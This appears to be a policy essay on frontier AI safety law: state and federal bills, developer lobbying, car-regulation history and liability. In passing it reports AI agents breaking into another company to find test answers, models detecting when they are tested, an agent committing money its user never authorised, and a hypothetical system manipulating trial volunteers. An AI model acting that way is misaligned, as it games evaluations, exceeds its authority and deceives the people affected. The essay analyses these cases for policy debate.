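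After the intrusions of 2026, Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. In September, Kuang reported that he had revived the "kill switch", the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required (*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). On 18 November, he published recommendations on which an expert group had advised the state. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

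These are proposals. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. California could require reasonable care or something stricter, depending on baseline standards the state has yet to write.

### New York's deleted ban

New York came closer to banning unsafe releases. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The law firm Cooley's comparison of the original and amended texts, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), quotes the bill's central rule, which was that a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least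 $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon.

This was still well short of an absolute duty, because a developer could have released a model that posed a reasonable risk of mass casualties. But releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have broken the rule even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

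Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban on deployment that created an unreasonable risk of disaster, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law now resembles California's SB 53, from which it copies the duty to publish a framework and the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a somewhat lower threshold than New York's original one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

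Illinois passed a third state law in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's law adds independent audits, but none of the three sets a maximum level of risk.

### Drafts in Congress

The United States has no federal law that sets a safety standard for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed several standards.

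The most detailed standard is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of each. Licensed outside organisations would use this standard to assess the largest developers.

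The definition resembles Learned Hand's formula in weighing costs against benefits, but the two can give different answers. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. The benefits are fifty times the expected loss of $1 billion a year, so the model meets the benchmark. Now suppose a safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the chance of disaster, saving $500 million a year in expected losses. A developer that left it out would plainly be negligent under Hand's formula, even though the model would be acceptable without it under the bill's definition taken alone.

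The definition can also be stricter than reasonable care. If the same model brought benefits of only $500 million a year, it would fail the benchmark even if its developer had taken every known precaution, whereas a court applying the negligence standard might not find the developer at fault. The weakness in both cases is that someone has to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred may lead to the wrong answer.

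The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the bill for letting AI companies do this weighing themselves when they decide whether to release a risky model, since they have a strong incentive to release it. Under the bill, outside assessors would review the companies' risk management, but the developer would still make the first decision. ARI did credit the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment.

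Under the bill described in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Trahan's revision of November 2026 would also allow corrective orders.

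Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a September Reuters report on a different approach, being negotiated by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This is a duty of conduct, because a company can pursue a goal diligently and still miss it. The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. That power could turn out stricter than the duty, because officials could stop a developer that had taken every reasonable care. How strict depends on the meaning of "unsafe", and the negotiators had not published a text.

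The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's wording. An earlier bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

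None of these proposals would require a model to be safe at all times, and campaigners for tougher rules have mostly not asked for that either. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition of advocacy groups called for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The groups insisted that the government set the standards instead of the companies, but they did not say how much risk the standards should allow. Congress has also moved slowly. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

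Emergency powers resemble an absolute duty in that the developer's care is no defence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that is about to cause a disaster, however well its developer had behaved. Unlike with an absolute duty, the developer would break the law only by disobeying the order.

The threshold for using the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is also very high. The power would cover models in internal use, so it could have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agents broke into another company to look for test answers, and did no harm on that scale. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control. To suspend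 the model, the Secretary would have had to argue that agents capable of this attack were about to do something far worse, and then defend that prediction at the hearing.

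## Do developers resist binding safety duties, and does that decide the outcome?

In 2025 most large American AI developers were trying to hold back state AI laws. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were asking for government oversight, and President Trump was refusing. Developers as a group no longer oppose binding rules. They disagree about what the rules should require, especially whether a government should be able to stop a release, and none of the leading companies has asked for an absolute safety duty.

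### What each company has asked for

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that powerful models should be licensed. In 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, and the company lobbied against SB 53, California's disclosure law. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring tighter security and the monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

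OpenAI has been more cautious about giving anyone a veto. Its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), proposed that the government evaluate the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would do the evaluation but could only recommend safeguards. If CAISI found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to publish the finding and its own response, but could then release the model anyway. The developer could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

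By September, OpenAI was asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that developers should have to monitor models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". Lehane did not specify how strict this duty would be. If a company had to convince a regulator before it could continue, the duty would resemble Russell's burden of proof, but if it only had to file a report, the duty would be closer to disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists a compulsory alignment test before deployment among the company's requests, but Lehane's post describes that test as a step OpenAI itself took before using its Astra model more widely inside the company. A week later, OpenAI backed the independent audits in the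 FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025 and supported SB 53, as 404 Media notes. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) accepted that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Under one option, an agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

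Anthropic also suggested ways to limit that power. The agency might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator without enough access. A finding of significant catastrophic risk would also count, but only if it came from the developer or the independent evaluator. If both missed a danger that the agency's staff could see, the agency could not act. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants an agency that can block releases from its first day, like the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic is more tentative in the framework, suggesting that lawmakers could begin with something lighter.

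In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. According to Axios, it would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised the plan. Microsoft published its own code of conduct in September, and it had agreed in May, with Google and xAI, to give the government early access to models for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Both of Microsoft's commitments are voluntary.

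Meta has resisted most consistently. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order that would have let companies volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI were in favour. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, joined a last-minute campaign against the order. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, led the campaign. He feared that the tests would work as a licensing system and that a later president could make them compulsory.

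Trump postponed the order and in June signed one on voluntary reviews. Sacks's fear had some basis. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The president and the chief executives

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would match him, and Musk agreed.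 In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed a statement asking the government to help build the means to slow development if necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and compared it to a Trojan horse. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). At least that month, the president was a bigger obstacle to federal rules than the heads of three leading laboratories.

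The executives mainly asked for a slower pace and outside scrutiny, which differs from a duty covering everything a deployed model does. A law could slow the development of new models without making the pharmacy's chatbot any safer. Altman wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

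Companies can also abandon safety commitments that no law requires them to keep. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer would do little good if others carried on. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. These reasons support binding law, because a rule that applies to every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only one to stop. In the letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September, safety groups wrote that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

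### Election money and preemption

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors have given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The total includes donations to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that hide their donors. The centre campaigns for stricter rules on political money. By some measures, the American AI market has already passed $100 billion in revenue this year, so the donations are less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The industry could afford to spend far more against a law that threatened its main products.

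The total includes Anthropic's money, so it does not measure spending against regulation. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company's contribution is restricted to policy education. In June Amodei promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's proposal on testing frontier models.

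The best-known group on the other side, Leading the Future, campaigns against state AI rules. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web notes that Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and that OpenAI was supporting state bills in California at the same time. The group has pledged $5 million for the Florida governor's race.

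Groups like this mainly want preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to identify state laws they considered onerous, and it put some states' broadband funding at risk. But a president cannot repeal state laws by order, so they stayed in force unless a court or Congress intervened.

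In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower, three-year ban. It would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For example, a state could not make developers follow its own testing rules during training, but it could still forbid a pharmacy chain from offering an unsupervised chatbot. Federal duties would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce those duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one, so that states could not respond to new dangers.

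The companies also disagree about preemption. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once it has passed a comprehensive federal framework. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal, and only for the functions that law covered. For a state that wanted a strict safety duty, the terms of preemption matter more than the companies' general support for regulation, because a weak federal law with broad preemption could leave the public with less protection than no federal law at all.

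Public opinion is another constraint on the industry. Kahn reports a poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing of models before release, and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block those that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and voters may like them less when they learn what they would lose. Still, the poll gives little reason to think these rules are too unpopular to pass.

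### The developers' reasons

Some of the objections are sound, particularly the complaint about vague standards. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the discovery of a jailbreak in Fable. Anthropic said the order effectively forced it to disable both models for every customer. It disputed the severity of the flaw and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The argument about releases is plausible, since AISI has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested.

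No other official action has come as close to enforcing an absolute duty on a leading model, and developers had no published standard to meet. The following month, Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on "regulation without transparent or complete rules". But the way to fix an unclear rule is to clarify it, and Anthropic and the government began discussing a common way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

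Developers also complain that state laws conflict. An OpenAI representative warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" while testifying for a bill to limit developers' liability, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation in general, where fifty sets of rules could be a serious burden. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that the California, New York and Illinois laws share common requirements. The laws would conflict only if one state required what another prohibited. Where they merely differ, a developer can often follow the strictest. For example, New York will allow 72 hours to report a serious incident and California generally allows 15 days, so a company that reports within 72 hours usually satisfies both.

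Trump, Vance and Sacks's main objection is competition with China. A safety rule for models sold in the United States would also bind a Chinese company that sold its models there, just as American safety standards bind imported cars. It would not bind that company in other markets, or the Chinese military. A rule about how companies train their models would fall almost entirely on domestic developers. The objection is therefore stronger against limits on development than against product standards, and it also depends on how long the rule would delay a release. When Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down, he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness. According to Axios, Altman wants an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

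Open-weight models are a harder problem because a developer cannot recall a model whose parameters it has published. A duty to keep that model safe at all times would in practice prohibit publication. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as fearing that a small group of companies would then control AI. Lehane replies that most open models do not compete at the frontier, so a law limited to frontier capabilities would not cover them. That works for weaker models, but if an open model has a dangerous capability, lawmakers have to decide whether the benefits of publication justify a risk that nobody can reverse.

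Strict rules can also deprive people of useful products. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The size of the loss depends on the rule. Withdrawing the pharmacy's chatbot would prevent one dangerous answer in every ten million conversations, but it would take away whatever help the other 9,999,999 provided. Customers would lose much less from an audit. Sacks makes the same objection to any federal regulation, and though it is least convincing against voluntary tests, Sacks made it to those too.

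Critics of the companies worry instead that large developers support regulation because it will hurt their smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the duties OpenAI wanted could create a "moat" around established firms, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had similarly warned California in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Amodei responded to such criticism in an online exchange, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026).

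The thresholds in the companies' proposals answer part of the criticism. Anthropic's would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. This would exempt start-ups, but also any small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. The Next Web's better criticism is that well-funded laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list. A company that supports a duty it already meets gives up little, so its support does not show that the duty is strict enough.

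### Emission limits that carmakers called impossible

Developers' opposition to a rule, like their support, proves little about it. The American car industry twice fought safety or pollution rules that it later complied with.

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxide emissions by the same proportion a year later. It based the figures on what public health required, without knowing whether anyone could meet them. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production after the start of 1975.

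The law allowed the EPA to postpone the limits for a year if the technology was not available. The EPA refused in 1972, and the manufacturers sued. The next year, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, the D.C. Circuit told the agency to reconsider. The court weighed the risk that wrongly granting a delay would leave the public breathing dirtier air for a time against the risk that wrongly refusing one might force a major manufacturer to stop selling cars. The EPA then gave the companies their extra year but set interim limits. To meet those limits, the companies fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases.

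Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several times, so the original hydrocarbon limit did not apply until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. In 1977 Congress raised the nitrogen oxide limit to two and a half times the planned figure, and the stricter limit did not become a general federal requirement until the 1990s. The carmakers were largely right that they could not meet every limit on time, but wrong that the limits were unattainable. Congress would have set weaker targets if it had believed them completely, and might have forced factories to close if it had ignored them completely.

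The American emission limits for 1975 applied to imports as well as domestic cars, so they gave an advantage to whichever company met them first. Honda showed in 1972 that a small car could meet them without a catalytic converter. This is not how opponents of AI regulation expect foreign competition to work.

### Two decades of argument over airbags

The airbag took longer still. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring cars to protect people in a crash without any action by them, which meant airbags or, later, automatic seat belts. Over the next 12 years, successive administrations adopted, postponed, suspended, revived and then cancelled the requirement.

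Insurance companies challenged the cancellation, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* in 1983. The Court wrote that the car industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag for nearly a decade and had lost because the device proved effective. It said the government could not abandon the standard merely because manufacturers had chosen easily detached automatic belts. A new rule phased in automatic protection between the 1987 and 1990 model years, about two decades after the first proposal. Congress then required front airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

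The government estimates that front airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017. They also killed about 290 people, many of them children, mostly because the early designs inflated with too much force. Engineers in the industry had warned about the danger to children. Their companies were wrong to treat the airbag as unworkable, but regulators would have saved lives by heeding that warning. An absolute duty never to injure a passenger would have made the early airbag unlawful, even though it prevented far more deaths than it caused.

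Resistance in these cases delayed the rules and changed their terms, but it didn't show that the rules could not work. Likewise, Zuckerberg's opposition to voluntary AI testing doesn't show that testing is impractical. The case against requiring models never to fail rests on jailbreak tests, failure rates and the limits of proof, so it would be just as strong if every developer supported that requirement.

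### Forecast costs and actual costs

Comparisons across many rules are better evidence than two famous cases. In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, published one of the best-known comparisons. They compared the forecast cost of 28 regulations, most of them American, with the cost researchers found afterwards. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

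For rules made by the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often below the forecast because the rules achieved less than planned, for instance because some companies did not comply. A low total therefore does not necessarily mean that regulation was cheaper than expected for what it achieved. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter each, and only 600 do. The total cost is $400 million below the forecast, but each filter costs what the agency predicted, and the public gets 40 per cent less protection than planned.

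Most of those forecasts came from regulators, and industry's forecasts have sometimes been much further off. Before Congress passed its acid rain programme in 1990, some in the electricity industry predicted that power stations would pay up to $1,500 for each ton of sulphur dioxide they avoided. For most of the 1990s, a permit to emit a ton cost less than $200. The programme let companies trade permits and choose how to cut their emissions, and they found cheaper methods than anyone had expected. Harrington and his colleagues found that regulators, too, had consistently overestimated unit costs for rules of this kind.

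These comparisons probably make regulation look somewhat more feasible than it is. Researchers can measure a rule's actual cost only if it took effect and companies complied, so the comparisons leave out rules so demanding that Congress repealed them or a court struck them down first. For example, they could not include the ban on saccharin, which Congress suspended before it began. The findings therefore justify scepticism about a developer's estimate of what audits or monitoring would cost, but they provide little evidence about a duty that nobody has ever met.

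### Where the comparison with cars fails

The carmakers had a measurable target, a hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile. A laboratory could check it by running a car through a standard driving cycle and analysing the exhaust, so engineers knew after each test how far they still had to go. An AI developer told to make a model safe has no comparable number, and results on today's benchmarks can change with the wording of a question or the choice of judge.

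The airbag rule ran into this problem on a small scale. In 1972, in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, a federal appeals court accepted that the government could demand technology that was not yet ready. But it held up the rule because the crash-test dummy was described so loosely that two laboratories could build different dummies and get different results from the same car. The department had to specify the dummy in more detail before it could enforce the standard. A test for a general-purpose AI model is harder to specify than a dummy's weight and joint stiffness, because users may ask the model anything.

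Congress required carmakers to cut emissions by 90 per cent, not to eliminate them, which allowed for old engines, cold mornings and imperfect converters. The equivalent for the pharmacy's chatbot would be a cut from one dangerous answer in ten million to one in a hundred million. The history of emission limits gives some hope that developers under pressure could meet a target like that, even if they now called it impossible, but no reason to expect that they could eliminate dangerous answers entirely.

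Companies can also respond to a measurable target by designing products to perform well only during the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions from cars on ordinary roads. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, even though no engineer programmed them to cheat. Regulators would therefore need to measure how often models do harm in ordinary use.

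## Can liability do the work of a safety mandate?

A claim for damages is based on harm that has already happened, so a developer can't design around it the way Volkswagen's engineers designed around a laboratory test. The court doesn't need a benchmark to predict the harm, and legislators don't have to specify how safe a model must be. The developer pays for the harm its model causes and decides for itself which safeguards are worth the cost.

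### What a developer does when it has to pay

Much of the economic theory comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example, with invented figures, that also applies to a chatbot.

Suppose a developer licenses its model to firms in one industry, where the model would cause $15 million of harm a year without extra safeguards. Moderate safeguards would cost $3 million a year and reduce the harm to $10 million. Strong safeguards would cost $6 million and reduce it to $8 million. The moderate safeguards are best because they prevent $5 million of harm for $3 million, and the strong ones would cost another $3 million but prevent only another $2 million of harm.

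Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the safeguards and the harm, so it chooses moderate safeguards to minimize its total cost. Under negligence, a court with the same figures would treat moderate safeguards as reasonable care, so the developer would spend $3 million on them and the victims would bear the remaining $10 million of harm. Both rules produce the same safeguards if the court sets the standard correctly. Both also leave $10 million of harm a year that an absolute duty would forbid but the developer has no reason to prevent.

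The choice of rule affects how widely the developer releases the model. Suppose the developer can expand into more industries, each of which brings in less revenue than the one before but needs the same safeguards and suffers the same harm. The table gives yearly totals in millions of dollars.

| Industries | Revenue | Safeguards | Harm | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
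| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 59 | 19 |

The developer earns the most by operating in three industries under negligence, but in two under strict liability. The third industry brings in $9 million but costs $13 million in safeguards and harm. Under negligence, a careful developer still expands into it because other people bear $10 million of that cost.

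Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) states the result in general form. Let *z* be the number of industries, *b*(*z*) the revenue, *x* the spending on safeguards in each industry, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm it does. Under strict liability, the developer maximises *b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*). Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care maximises *b*(*z*) − *zx*. The difference for each industry is *p*(*x*)*h*, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care. This difference matters far more for a product that stays dangerous when made carefully than for one that becomes almost harmless.

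In principle a negligence court could ask whether the developer should have released the model at all, but courts rarely do. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this with the case of a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a large car.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot check. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how carefully its staff read odd conversations and follow them up. No injured customer could prove that the staff had read too few, but a developer that pays for every injury has a reason to make sure they read enough.

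The table assumes that revenue reflects what the model is worth to the people who use it. If customers in the third industry paid $9 million for something worth $15 million to them, the release would be worth its $13 million cost, but strict liability would prevent it. This is a real concern for chatbots that many people use for free.

### When lawsuits work better than regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

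The developer usually knows more about everyday chatbot harm than a regulator could. It has the usage logs, receives the complaints and can try out a new filter within days, so there is a good case for letting it choose the safeguards and making it pay for mistakes. The developer's advantage is less clear for catastrophic harm. It still knows its own model best, but governments know more about biological and chemical weapons, partly because much of that knowledge is secret. A body such as AISI can also try the same attack on several companies' models.

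The two kinds of harm differ most in whether the developer can pay for them. The pharmacy model's injuries cost $36.5 million a year, which a large developer can easily afford. American agencies generally value preventing one death at around $13 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of around $13 trillion. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cut the yearly chance of this disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand by spending $2 billion a year. The safeguard would prevent an expected $13 billion of harm a year. But the developer can lose only the $1 trillion it has, so the safeguard would save it an expected $1 billion a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would be better off financially without it.

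Damages exceed a smaller company's assets much sooner. A start-up with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 million accident as a $10 billion accident.

Companies can also avoid being sued for ordinary harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. If only one in five injuries caused by the pharmacy model led to a successful claim, the developer's yearly liability bill would fall from $36.5 million to $7.3 million, and it would turn down a $10 million filter that prevented every injury.

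AI agents make causation harder to establish. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the outreach but not the payment, and the developer could hardly have foreseen that deal. American negligence law generally requires the harm to be foreseeable. Some scholars reply that it is enough to foresee that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, but Yao objects that this does not settle how to divide the blame between user and developer. Yao proposes that courts reconstruct the sequence of events from the agent's logs, which is possible only if someone has kept them.

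A liability system incurs legal costs only when somebody gets hurt. The pharmacy model injures about 37 people a year, and 37 lawsuits would probably cost less than government supervision of every firm that uses the model. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so supervising those companies would be cheap compared with the potential losses.

On these four considerations, liability suits ordinary chatbot harm fairly well, except for injuries that nobody traces. It suits catastrophe badly. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge about particular risks and companies do not expect to pay for all the harm they do.

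Van der Merwe and his co-authors would also use both liability and regulation, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. They see liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. A court can judge each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. Weil disagreed with their ranking in a reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He thinks a regulator cannot write rules that ensure safety when nobody knows how to make the most advanced systems safe.

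### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that no court can collect damages after human extinction, or after a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible. He proposes charging for that risk earlier through punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as the actual harm.

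His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. It manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The injured people could claim compensation, and the company could afford to pay it. But the case also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might wait for a chance to do something much worse.

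The scheme depends on how common such near misses are. Suppose a court could collect at most $10 billion from a developer. If there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each would cover a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If there are only ten, the charges would cover $100 billion, or one per cent of the loss. Weil gives the same two ratios and concedes that, with only ten near misses per catastrophe, his proposal would do little about the most extreme risks. In that case, he would consider requiring approval before release, as for medicines.

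The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of event Weil has in mind. The direct damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. A court applying Weil's rule would have to estimate how likely the agents' behaviour was to lead to a disaster of that kind. Experts could honestly give estimates as far apart as one in a million and one in a thousand. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the lower estimate would justify punitive damages of $10 million and the higher one $10 billion.

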